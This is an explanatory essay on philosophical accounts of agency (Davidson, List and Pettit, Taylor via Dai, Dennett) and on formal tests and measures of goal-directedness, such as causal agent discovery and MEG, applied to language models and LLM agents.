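# What makes an artificial agent an agent: mechanistic and volitional accounts, and whether they fit large language models

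## What is an agent, and why ask it of language models?

In the broadest philosophical sense, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. Adult humans are the standard case. Philosophers also argue over whether animals, companies and states are agents, and computer scientists have long used the word for certain kinds of program. Whether language models, the neural networks that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, are agents has become a practical question because developers now connect them to browsers, email accounts and programming tools and sell the result as "AI agents". If such a system deletes the wrong files, we can ask whether it did something or whether something merely happened, and whether it could deserve blame if it did act.

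Philosophers answer differently because they disagree about what agency is. On mechanistic accounts, an agent is anything with the right causal capacities: it represents the world, has goals and acts on both. On volitional accounts, an agent must also have purposes of its own and must consider, when choosing, what kind of being it will become. Both kinds of account stem from an older problem about human action.

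### Doing and happening

Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, approaches that problem by describing an ordinary morning. A violin woke him. He got up, shaved, poured some coffee, stumbled on a rug and spilled the coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. He did some of these things, such as getting up and shaving, while others, such as waking to the violin and stumbling, happened to him. Grammar does not mark the difference, since "I contracted malaria" has the same form as "I danced".

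If I tip out my cup of coffee on purpose, spilling the coffee is my action. If I tip it out on purpose but think it holds tea, I don't spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still something I did. If you jog my elbow and the coffee spills, spilling it is not my action. Davidson concludes that an event is a person's action if there is at least one true description under which the person did it intentionally. In the tea case, that description is "emptying the cup".

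We then need to explain "intentionally", and the usual answer goes back to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. On this view, his desire moves him to act, and reasoning directs the action by working out how much he should pay.

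Davidson turned this into a theory of what it is to act for a reason. The reason consists of a desire (or some other favourable attitude, such as a sense of duty) and a belief that the action will serve it, and the pair causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry has an example that shows why the causal part matters. Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes the barber sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. On Davidson's view, the first pair is his reason because it caused him to go.

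Later philosophers found the account too simple. I can want clean teeth, know that a dentist would clean them, and still not go for years, so many of them add a separate state, the intention, that settles what I am going to do. The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson himself imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers still do not agree on what the right way is.

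Even so, this causal account remains the standard one. It implies, though its founders did not have this in mind, that the capacity to act depends on functional organisation (which inner states cause which movements) rather than on being made of flesh and blood. Whether a machine can act then depends on whether it has states that deserve the names "belief" and "desire". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, it is far from obvious that a machine has them if such states must really exist inside the system.

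### Four meanings of "agent"

Much of the confusion about AI agents comes from the word "agent", which has a very broad meaning in computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list this alongside six later definitions, some of which require more, such as an agenda of the system's own or planning over many steps. They characterise agency as goal-directed action with limited outside control, and deliberately don't require humanlike mental states. They point out that a robot can cross a room efficiently without having humanlike beliefs about it.

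An intentional agent must meet a more demanding standard, which is to pursue its goals by acting on its representations of the world. A cat stalking a bird seems to be one. Davidson would have disagreed, because he held that only a creature with language can have beliefs and desires. That restriction seems rather odd now that machines produce fluent language, because it excludes cats but may not exclude those machines.

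The cat is not a moral agent, because a moral agent can judge its choices right or wrong and act on that judgment. Both kinds of agent differ from a moral patient, the philosophical term for a being that can be wronged. Someone who torments a cat or a newborn baby wrongs it, even though neither can wrong anybody. So an argument that a language model acts, or that it fails to act, does not by itself settle whether anyone could wrong it. A company that describes its product as an agent may be correct by the textbook definition without having shown anything about the other three.

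Responsibility is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a toddler in a parked car pulls the handbrake lever, and the car rolls into a neighbour's fence. The toddler is causally responsible, because pulling the lever led to the broken fence. The toddler even acted intentionally, under the description "pulling the lever". But we don't blame the toddler. If anyone is morally responsible, it is the adult who left the child alone in the car, although that adult never touched the brake. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit, and knowing who caused the damage isn't enough to determine that.

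In ordinary speech, as Davidson remarked, to call someone the agent of an event is typically to accuse them. This link between agency and blame is part of why the vocabulary matters for AI. A March 2026 opinion piece in Undark warns that granting AI agents even limited legal personhood would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people excuse themselves by saying that the bot did it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly objects that the phrase "the system decided" draws attention away from the company that set the model up and released it knowing its limits. Both warnings are about how people will use a word, and they would hold even if some machines turned out to be agents in a rich sense. *Agents Without Agency* goes further, arguing that agency is a relation rather than a property of individuals, and that it is inseparable from the social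 practice of calling one another to account.

### From predicting text to buying a train ticket

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Its core is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, then

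*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T*, the "temperature", is a setting: a low value piles nearly all the probability onto the highest-scoring tokens, and a high value spreads it out. After the words "She poured herself a cup of", the network might give "tea" 45 per cent, "coffee" 40 per cent and "water" 3 per cent. The program then draws one token at random in line with these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such draws. The weights stay the same throughout, and only the text grows.

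The weights come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and compares the network's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. It then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and argument, because these help it predict text. It can then continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper.

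Developers therefore train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and a training program adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network rates highly. Some developers also write a constitution, a document describing the values and conduct they want. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published a method for using such a document in training. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the document's principles and rewrites it, and developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model replaces the human judges and picks which of two answers fits the principles better. Developers now commonly add a stage that rewards the model for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as those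 in mathematics or programming.

The resulting system outputs only text. An LLM agent is such a model inside a loop. Suppose a user asks for a cheap train ticket to Leeds on Friday. A surrounding program gives the model this task, a list of tools and the format for calling each one. The model produces a line in the format of a timetable search. The program recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. After several rounds, the model produces a payment command, which the program carries out, and the user is charged forty pounds. A file of notes can carry information over to the next task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise describe the recent generation of AI agents as large general-purpose models with added scaffolding for reasoning, memory and tool use.

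The network computes token probabilities in the loop the same way it does in a chat, but a sampled line of text can now cause a payment. We can say that one program drew tokens at random and another executed them, or that the system had the goal of getting a cheap ticket and information about the timetable, which together led to the purchase. Both descriptions may be true, just as several descriptions of the spilled coffee were. Philosophers dispute whether the system bought the ticket intentionally under any description, and whether that would be enough to make it an agent in a sense that matters morally.

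### Dai's two views

In *Beyond Personhood*, Jessica Dai (2024), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented this dispute to AI researchers as a choice between two traditions. She was responding to studies that give language models moral dilemmas written for people and score the answers as if the model were the one deciding. In one, the dilemma is whether to drop a cinder block on a teenager's head to prevent a deadly explosion. In another, researchers gave GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, a psychologists' test of moral development and placed it in the range of a graduate student. Dai objects that these researchers assume one view of agency without saying so.

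The mechanistic view holds that agency is the ability to take action in the world given some information. Dai takes *Group Agency* (2011) by Christian List and Philip Pettit as its representative text. For List and Pettit, an agent must have, roughly, representations, goals and the capacity to act on them. Dai draws the volitional view from Charles Taylor's *Philosophical Papers* (1985), where the mark of human agency is "strong evaluation", which means judging one's own desires as worthy or unworthy. Dai first called this view "active" and took the label "volitional" from an anonymous reviewer.

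List, Pettit and Taylor all work in political philosophy, and none of these texts is mainly about computers. List and Pettit asked whether an organised group, such as a company or a state, can be an agent and bear responsibility as a whole. They needed a definition that does not assume a human body, so it transfers easily to machines. Taylor asked what is distinctive about persons.

The mechanistic and volitional views each have their own account of the moral agent. Dai traces the mechanistic account to Plato's claim that virtue is knowledge: a moral agent works out what is right and acts accordingly, and a moral failure is ultimately a failure to know something. The volitional account comes from Aristotle, who held that people become good by practice. In Dai's example, a good driver on the mechanistic view knows the rules and the best response to every state of the road, but on the volitional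 view must also keep choosing to drive well.

Dai defines a mechanistic moral agent slightly differently in her paper and in her 2024 talk, both titled *Beyond Personhood*. In the slides for the talk, it is any mechanistic agent that has the task of making morally significant decisions. In the paper, only an agent that can bear moral responsibility qualifies. An LLM agent that sorts asylum applications would meet the first definition but might well fail the second, so the stricter definition is the better test of her argument.

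For each view, Dai asks what developers should build, what ideal behaviour would be, and who or what is responsible when a system has caused harm. She concludes that AI systems may be agents on the mechanistic view but not on the volitional view, and that they are not moral agents on either. She therefore thinks researchers should treat the ethically significant behaviour of AI as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims make decisions, and not as the conduct of an agent.

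Dai reached this position in steps. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, *Beyond Personhood*, she allowed that people might fundamentally disagree about whether AI is an agent, and she based her argument on the political process alone. She added the two views and her verdict on each in the April 2024 preprint. *Position: Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) was published in the proceedings of that July's International Conference on Machine Learning, with the same abstract as the preprint. The word "Position" in the title marks it as a paper that argues for a standpoint.

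Dai presents the views as competitors and does not say which is true of human beings. It is less certain than she suggests that they compete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not entirely clear whether Taylor meant to replace the causal account of action or to add to it an account of the kind of agency that only persons have. If he meant to add to it, a language model could be an agent on the causal account and still lack the agency particular to persons, and part of the disagreement would be about which of the two should be called agency.

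## What makes something an agent on the mechanistic view?

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent has representational states, which record how things are in its environment. It has motivational states, which specify how things are to be. It can also process these states together so that it intervenes when its environment does not match its motivations.

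List and Pettit's example is a simple robot, which *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes again. Its one goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. It has sensors that continually scan the table top, wheels for moving, a grip, and levers for lifting. Suppose a bottle falls over near the far edge. The sensors put the robot into a state that corresponds to a bottle of that size lying in that spot, and this state is the representation. The motivation is a standing specification, built into the robot, that bottles are to be upright. Because the two don't match, the robot rolls across, grips the bottle and lifts it. Once the bottle is upright, the two match and the robot stops.

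A system can meet some of these conditions and not others. A security camera that registers the fallen bottle represents it but has no state that counts as wanting it upright. A machine that swept its arm across the table every ten seconds might occasionally set a bottle upright, but it wouldn't be responding to where the bottles were. If someone cut the cable between the robot's sensors and its wheels, the robot could keep both states and still not be an agent, because neither would lead to action.

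The robot must be rational in a modest sense, though it needn't be conscious or use language. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, sets out List and Pettit's three standards: an agent's states must fit the facts, fit one another, and fit what the agent does. Laukyte imagines a thermostat that registers 15°C, is set to 25°C and cools the room to 10°C. If it normally does this, we can't make sense of it as pursuing 25°C. Pettit's robot may occasionally misjudge a bottle's position in odd lighting, or knock a glass off the edge of the table, but it is still an agent because it is reliable in normal conditions.

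Pettit also wants to exclude the sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun. The sunflower responds only to changes in the sun's angle, whereas the robot has to adjust to the size, shape, distance and direction of each object. Pettit therefore makes flexibility part of agency, although he relies on intuition to judge how much variation is enough.

### Companies and crowds

List and Pettit wanted the definition for organisations, not robots. We say that a company wants to enter the German market, or that a government believes a treaty is void. If such statements are literally true, a company might have duties that none of its employees has, or deserve blame that none of them deserves. According to *Group Agency*, social science, law, morality and politics all have to take account of such agents. A definition written only for groups would have been ad hoc, as List (2019) explains in *Group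 Responsibility*, and would have left unclear what companies have in common with people and robots.

Many groups don't meet the general conditions. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water. They act together, but there may be no answer to what the group would have done had the child been stuck on a crumbling cliff, because nothing about its organisation settles this. A company, by contrast, has standing procedures for working out what to do as circumstances change, and these procedures survive changes of staff. It can therefore pursue its purposes across many situations, as the robot does.

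*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2016) describes two earlier explanations of how a group can be one agent, both of which List and Pettit rejected. On the "animation" theory, a group has a life separate from its members, which is hard to believe. On the "authorisation" theory, the members simply give someone the authority to speak for them. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes thought that the majority vote could serve as this spokesperson. List and Pettit object that majorities can contradict themselves even when no voter does.

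### The voting paradox

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract prohibited a certain action and the defendant took that action. The judges' opinions are as follows.

| | Was there an obligation? | Did the defendant do it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
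| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, since each finds the defendant liable exactly when he or she accepts both premises. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was an obligation, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This contradicts the law that all three judges accept. It happens because a different majority accepts each premise. Judges 1 and 2 accept one, and Judges 1 and 3 accept the other, so only Judge 1 accepts both.

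A court with these three views would have a reason to order damages and a reason to dismiss the case. To act sensibly, it must overrule the majority on at least one question. The defendant is liable if the judges vote only on the premises and derive the verdict from them, but not if they vote only on the verdict. The same opinions therefore produce opposite verdicts under different procedures, so how each judge would vote on liability isn't enough to determine the court's view of it.

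List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose that a group needs views on several logically connected questions, and that some rule turns its members' views into the group's. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, quotes the four conditions that we might want the rule to satisfy:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of views that the members might hold, as long as each member's views are consistent and complete.
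- **Collective rationality:** the group's views are also consistent and complete.
- **Anonymity:** every member's views count equally.
- **Systematicity:** the group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question, and depends on them in the same way for every question.

No rule satisfies all four, so a group has to give something up. It could give up complete views and require very large majorities. If there are *k* questions, and the group adopts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept it, the group can't contradict itself. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject any given adopted answer, and there are at most *k* such answers, so the members who reject at least one make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts every adopted answer, and since that member is consistent, the adopted answers are too. For the court's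 three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds. Every vote was two to one, exactly two-thirds, so the court would have no view on any of them.

Giving some judges' opinions more weight than others' would also avoid the contradiction, but List and Pettit think this is undemocratic and wastes what the other judges know. They prefer to relax systematicity, so that votes on some questions can settle the group's view on others. One way to do this is to derive the verdict from the premises. Another is Pettit's "straw vote", in which the members vote on one question at a time, check each result against the earlier ones and reopen the matter if they conflict.

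The paradox also bears on the objection that talk of group agents is only a metaphor. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. On his view, if we say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most industrial workers are. List concedes that Quinton may be right about the working class, which is not organised enough to be an agent. For an organised group, List gives a version of the court case with three premises: the defendant did the action, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different premise, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But each premise has a majority of two to one, so if the court derives its verdict from the majority view on each premise, it finds the defendant liable. That verdict can't be a summary of the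 judges' opinions on liability, because no judge thinks the defendant is liable.

Moen replies that the members of a group can foresee such results. Suppose that the court in the first case votes only on the premises. Judge 2, who thinks that the defendant didn't do it, can prevent a finding of liability by pretending to believe that there was no obligation. This changes the majority on the first premise, and therefore the verdict. To explain that verdict we need to know what Judge 2 wanted, and we would miss this if we treated the court as a single agent reasoning from its premises. Moen concludes that we should explain what groups do solely in terms of individuals. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, deny that the theorem's conditions are a natural description of real groups, and Flanagan (2017) argues that the results make group agency non-rational, unlike the agency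 of individuals.

Moen's argument seems right for groups whose members care more about the outcome than about voting honestly. How many groups are like that is an empirical question. The argument doesn't count against the robot, whose parts have no preferences and can't vote strategically, but the theorem doesn't count in the robot's favour either. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List acknowledges that he has no such theorem for AI systems and argues that he doesn't need one. A group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members think and do, so we might suspect that the group's attitudes are nothing more than that. An AI system's designers only cause its states, much as parents help to cause their children's characters, and we don't usually think that an adult's decisions are really the parents' decisions.

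### The argument from explanation

A group's views can differ from its members' views only if the group has views at all, and the voting paradox doesn't prove that it does. For this, List offers a separate argument:

*Premise 1.* We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without ascribing intentional agency to them.

*Premise 2.* If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in assuming it really has that property.

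*Conclusion.* We have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

To support the first premise, List points out that economists explain what firms do by treating them as seeking profit based on beliefs about their markets. Scholars of the Cold War similarly modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. The second premise reflects a general policy of relying on our best scientific theories to decide what exists. Physicists can't explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, which gives us reason to think both are real.

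The second premise is less secure than these examples suggest. An engineer calculating how water will flow through a pipe normally treats the water as a continuous substance. The engineer can't do without this assumption, because following every molecule would be hopeless, but it is false. List can answer that the justification was only provisional and that our evidence for molecules defeats it. A sceptic may then say that we have the same kind of evidence against group agents, since we know that a company consists of people. That doesn't follow, because a continuous substance can't consist of separate particles, whereas the three conditions allow an agent to have parts, even parts that are agents themselves. Being an agent may be more like being liquid, which a glass of water really is although no single molecule in it is.

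Roth (2014) argues in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own* that the argument is only as good as the theory behind it. Some theories in physics have no serious rivals, but the social sciences have plenty of theories that mention only individuals, and someone who finds group minds hard to believe in has a reason to prefer one of them. We can also use a theory to make predictions without believing in everything it mentions.

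Roth finds a more practical argument in Pettit's work. If the members of a political party want it to achieve anything, they have to keep its decisions consistent, whatever social scientists say about parties. This argument avoids the dispute about rival theories, but it depends on members who deliberate about what their group should do. A robot's circuits don't deliberate, so the case for a machine's agency has to rest on explaining its behavior. The rival explanation, in terms of code and circuits, is available in principle even when it is far too long for anyone to use.

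### Predictability as proof or as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account makes the choice between these explanations less pressing. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We do this with people all the time, but we do better to take the "physical stance" towards a volcano and predict its behavior from the laws of nature. For Dennett, anything about which we can make many useful predictions from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system, and there is no further question whether its beliefs are real.

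List disagrees. He holds that something is an agent only if it meets the three conditions, and that success in predicting its behavior by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it does. *Group Agency* was less clear about this. Moen reads its account of agency as based on interpretation, like Dennett's, and Roth finds it awkward that List and Pettit used Dennett's stance to defend the reality of group minds.

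A Punch and Judy show illustrates the difference between List's view and Dennett's. A child in the audience can predict, usually correctly, that the crocodile will go for the sausages. On List's view this success is misleading, because the glove puppet has no states that represent sausages. A follower of Dennett can't appeal to what is inside the puppet, but can reply that the predictions fail once the puppeteer's hand comes out, so the child was really predicting the puppeteer. The two views are harder to reconcile when a machine keeps behaving predictably by itself and nobody can find anything inside it that looks like a belief or a goal. Dennett would count it as an intentional system. List would have to say that the behaviour was misleading evidence, or that we hadn't looked properly inside the machine.

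List's view therefore requires an account of which internal states count as representations. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea draws the same distinction for AI systems. On some accounts, representing a goal just means showing a certain pattern of behaviour, while on others the system must have real internal representations. Shea argues that accounts of the second kind should also require some unity of purpose. A machine might then contain several goal-like states and still not be one agent, because those states don't belong to a single project.

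### Three kinds of hardware

Neither Dennett nor List requires an agent to be made of anything in particular. Similarly, a clock can run on a pendulum or a quartz crystal, because keeping time is what makes it a clock. Philosophers call a property "multiply realisable" if things with different physical makeups can have it, and functionalists hold that mental states are multiply realisable too. On their view, a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief in its system.

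List distinguishes three kinds of hardware that agency can run on: biological, electronic and social. When a cat stalks a bird, activity in its nervous system represents the bird. In Pettit's robot, an electronic state represents the bottle. In a company, a sales report that the managers have accepted might be the representation, a profit target the motivation, and the chain of command the means of acting on them. List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people instead of chips.

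Roth mentions that the philosopher Ned Block used groups to argue against functionalism, because it is implausible that they have certain mental states. If the right organisation were enough for pain, a large enough crowd with the right instructions would be in pain, which is hard to believe. This is more troubling for a theory of feeling than for a theory of agency, because List and Pettit's conditions for agency don't mention feeling. It would threaten them only if having a goal required being able to feel.

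### Thermostats, and goals worth having

The conditions may be too broad. List grants that we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them. It has a state that varies with the room's temperature, another that corresponds to the target temperature, and a switch that turns on the heating when the two differ. List accepts this result because he thinks agents range from very basic to extremely complex. Pettit's requirement of flexibility suggests that a thermostat isn't an agent, because, like a sunflower, it copes with changes in only one quantity. The co-authors List and Pettit therefore seem to draw the lower boundary of agency in different places. Laukyte says we can explain the thermostat's behaviour as if it were rational, but warns that this doesn't mean it wants anything.

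List could use that warning too. If being interpretable as an agent is only evidence of agency, then being able to interpret a thermostat as an agent doesn't settle whether it is one. But if the thermostat does qualify, this standard for agency is hardly stricter than the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook.

Pauer-Studer objects that the conditions leave out an agent's need to consider whether it has a reason to act on its desires, in light of the norms and values that make it the agent it is. We can explain the robot's movements by its program, but we ascribe beliefs and desires to it only as a metaphor. A hospital and a casino could use equally efficient procedures for turning information into action, but describing only those procedures would leave out most of what matters about each. List and Pettit do bring in critical reflection later, since a group needs a reason to overrule one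 vote and not another. Pauer-Studer thinks they add it to an account that has no place for it, because a group would already have to be an agent to choose how to form its views.

One reply is that the straw vote is a kind of reflection we can describe functionally. The members ask whether the group's views are consistent, and their answer leads the group to revise those views. Agency also can't generally require agents to choose how they form their attitudes. Nobody chose how their brain began to form beliefs in infancy, so by that standard nobody could have become an agent. Still, a court can make its judgments perfectly consistent without asking whether the law it applies is just. List and Pettit's three conditions don't distinguish an agent that asks whether its goals are worth pursuing from one that merely pursues them.

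### Persons who can give their word

List and Pettit require more of a person than of an agent. As Townsend explains in *Groups with minds of their own making*, they hold a "performative" conception, on which something is a person because of what it can do, above all because it can give others its word and answer for it. They reject the "intrinsicist" view that something is a person because of what it is made of, whether flesh or an immaterial soul.

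Pettit explains this by comparing three ways of telling someone what I intend. Suppose I *report* that I seem to intend to come to your party, as I might to a therapist, and then I stay at home. I can say either that I misread my own mind or that I changed it. If I *avow* the intention, by telling you that I mean to come, I give up the first excuse. If I *pledge* it, by promising to come, I give up both. With each step I have more to lose if I don't come, so you have more reason to rely on what I say.

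A company can do the same. If its authorised spokesperson announces that it will replace faulty kettles for five years, the company can't later excuse itself by saying it misread its own intentions, because the announcement created the intention. According to Pettit, it can also promise not to change its mind, if a reputation for keeping its word is valuable enough to make it keep the promise. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge it with reasons and it can answer with reasons.

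To speak for itself in this way, an agent must have some control over its own attitudes. For Pettit, this means checking its beliefs against one another, looking for more evidence, and using self-control when reasoning isn't enough. For example, someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong, but whose conviction is weakening, might shop only at stores that don't sell meat. Townsend objects that this kind of supervision doesn't adequately capture how we understand ourselves from the first-person point of view, or how people engage with one another.

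The performative conception makes "mechanistic" an awkward name for List and Pettit's position as a whole. Dai suggests describing the mechanistic agent as a black box that turns observations into actions. She also quotes Taylor, who says that on this view people stand out for their power to plan and calculate. By that measure, a navigation system that finds better routes than any driver would be partway to being a person. On List and Pettit's account it is no closer, because it can't give its word about anything. The arrival time it displays is a prediction, and nobody can hold the system to it as a promise.

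The label does fit in another respect. List and Pettit still define a person by a set of capacities, and Pettit explicitly allows that an agent may pursue its goals because someone designed it to. A company whose founders fixed all its purposes in advance could therefore be a person if it can make commitments, keep them and answer for any it fails to keep.

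## Can agency be tested for and measured by degrees?

List and Pettit share three conditions for agency but seem to differ on the thermostat. List counts it as a very simple agent, while Pettit's demand for flexibility seems to exclude it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to decide such cases. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. Suppose we rewired a thermostat's heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat would keep switching it on whenever the room got cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent under this definition.

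The definition is meant to capture Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe as well as a valve would, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would charge less if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues state the test in terms of causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables that it directly influences. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and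 another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30.

The same graph would fit a clockwork mouse that always rolls right. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a "mechanism" variable that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time and see whether the decision rule changes too. If they put the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so a real mouse that has learned of the change will go left, while the clockwork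 mouse will still go right. The real mouse will also switch if the ice instead gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

The test is fair only if the mouse can find out about the change. The experimenters therefore keep each change in place over many trials and examine the decision rule once the mouse has had time to learn.

Another experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means by making its chance of getting the cheese independent of where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

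Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds every agent and its goals under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available, which real mice don't do. Another is that no two agents have the same goal. When a human and a robot share a goal exactly, the procedure wrongly treats all their decisions as one agent's. It might also wrongly treat the strangers in Pettit's example, who form a human chain on a beach, as a single agent.

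### The process that built the system

If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to get more of them. Developers usually stop training before they deploy the policy. After that, the policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects from the start. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

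The test has some odd results. A moth that keeps circling a lamp fails it. The moth together with natural selection may pass, because moths might have evolved differently in a world full of lamps, but few people would call that combination an agent.

A frozen policy, whose program never changes after training, can also pass. If developers trained one in many houses, some with reversed heaters, it might learn to try the switch, check the thermometer and then decide what to do. It would then cope with the rewiring. Whether a system passes therefore depends on which changes we try, and there is no obvious list of changes that an agent must handle.

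### A number for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a number instead. They start from Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it, and they measure how much it helps. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that the system is pursuing a certain goal, more or less competently, and the other assumes that it chooses at random:

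MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*q*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log *q*(*D* | *s<sub>D</sub>*) − log(1/*n<sub>D</sub>*) ) ].

Here *π* is the system's actual policy, and *U* is a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*. For each decision, *s<sub>D</sub>* is the information the system has and *n<sub>D</sub>* is the number of options. E<sub>*π*</sub> is the average over what the system really does. The predictor *q* ranges over policies that achieve some given average utility and are otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of competence. For a single decision, *q* has the form

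*q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* · *u*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ<sub>*d′*</sub> exp(*β* · *u*(*d′*, *s*)),

where *u*(*d*, *s*) is the average utility of option *d* in situation *s*. This is the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with *β* in place of 1/*T*. A high *β* describes a system that nearly always takes the best option, and *β* = 0 describes one that chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it has utility −1. The best prediction comes from *β* = log 2, which gives the mouse a probability of exp(log 2)/(exp(log 2) + exp(−log 2)) = 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of going towards the cheese. The average log probability of what the mouse does is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guessing it is log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's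 score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. They accept this because the score reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, though they note that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

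This measure and the causal test give different results for a thermostat. In a simple model, the room is either too cold or too warm, and the goal is a room at the right temperature. A working thermostat always chooses correctly, so it scores 0.69, like the perfect mouse. If we reverse the heater, the thermostat always chooses wrongly but still scores 0.69, although under the causal test this change shows that it isn't an agent. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their measure describes behaviour only in the circumstances they observed. They suggest that repeating it after interventions like Kenton's might separate true goals from goals that merely fit the behaviour so far.

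The score also depends on which goals the researchers consider. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal, but 16.8 when three did, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed. When the researchers instead let an algorithm search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36 however large the goal was, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if no others counted.

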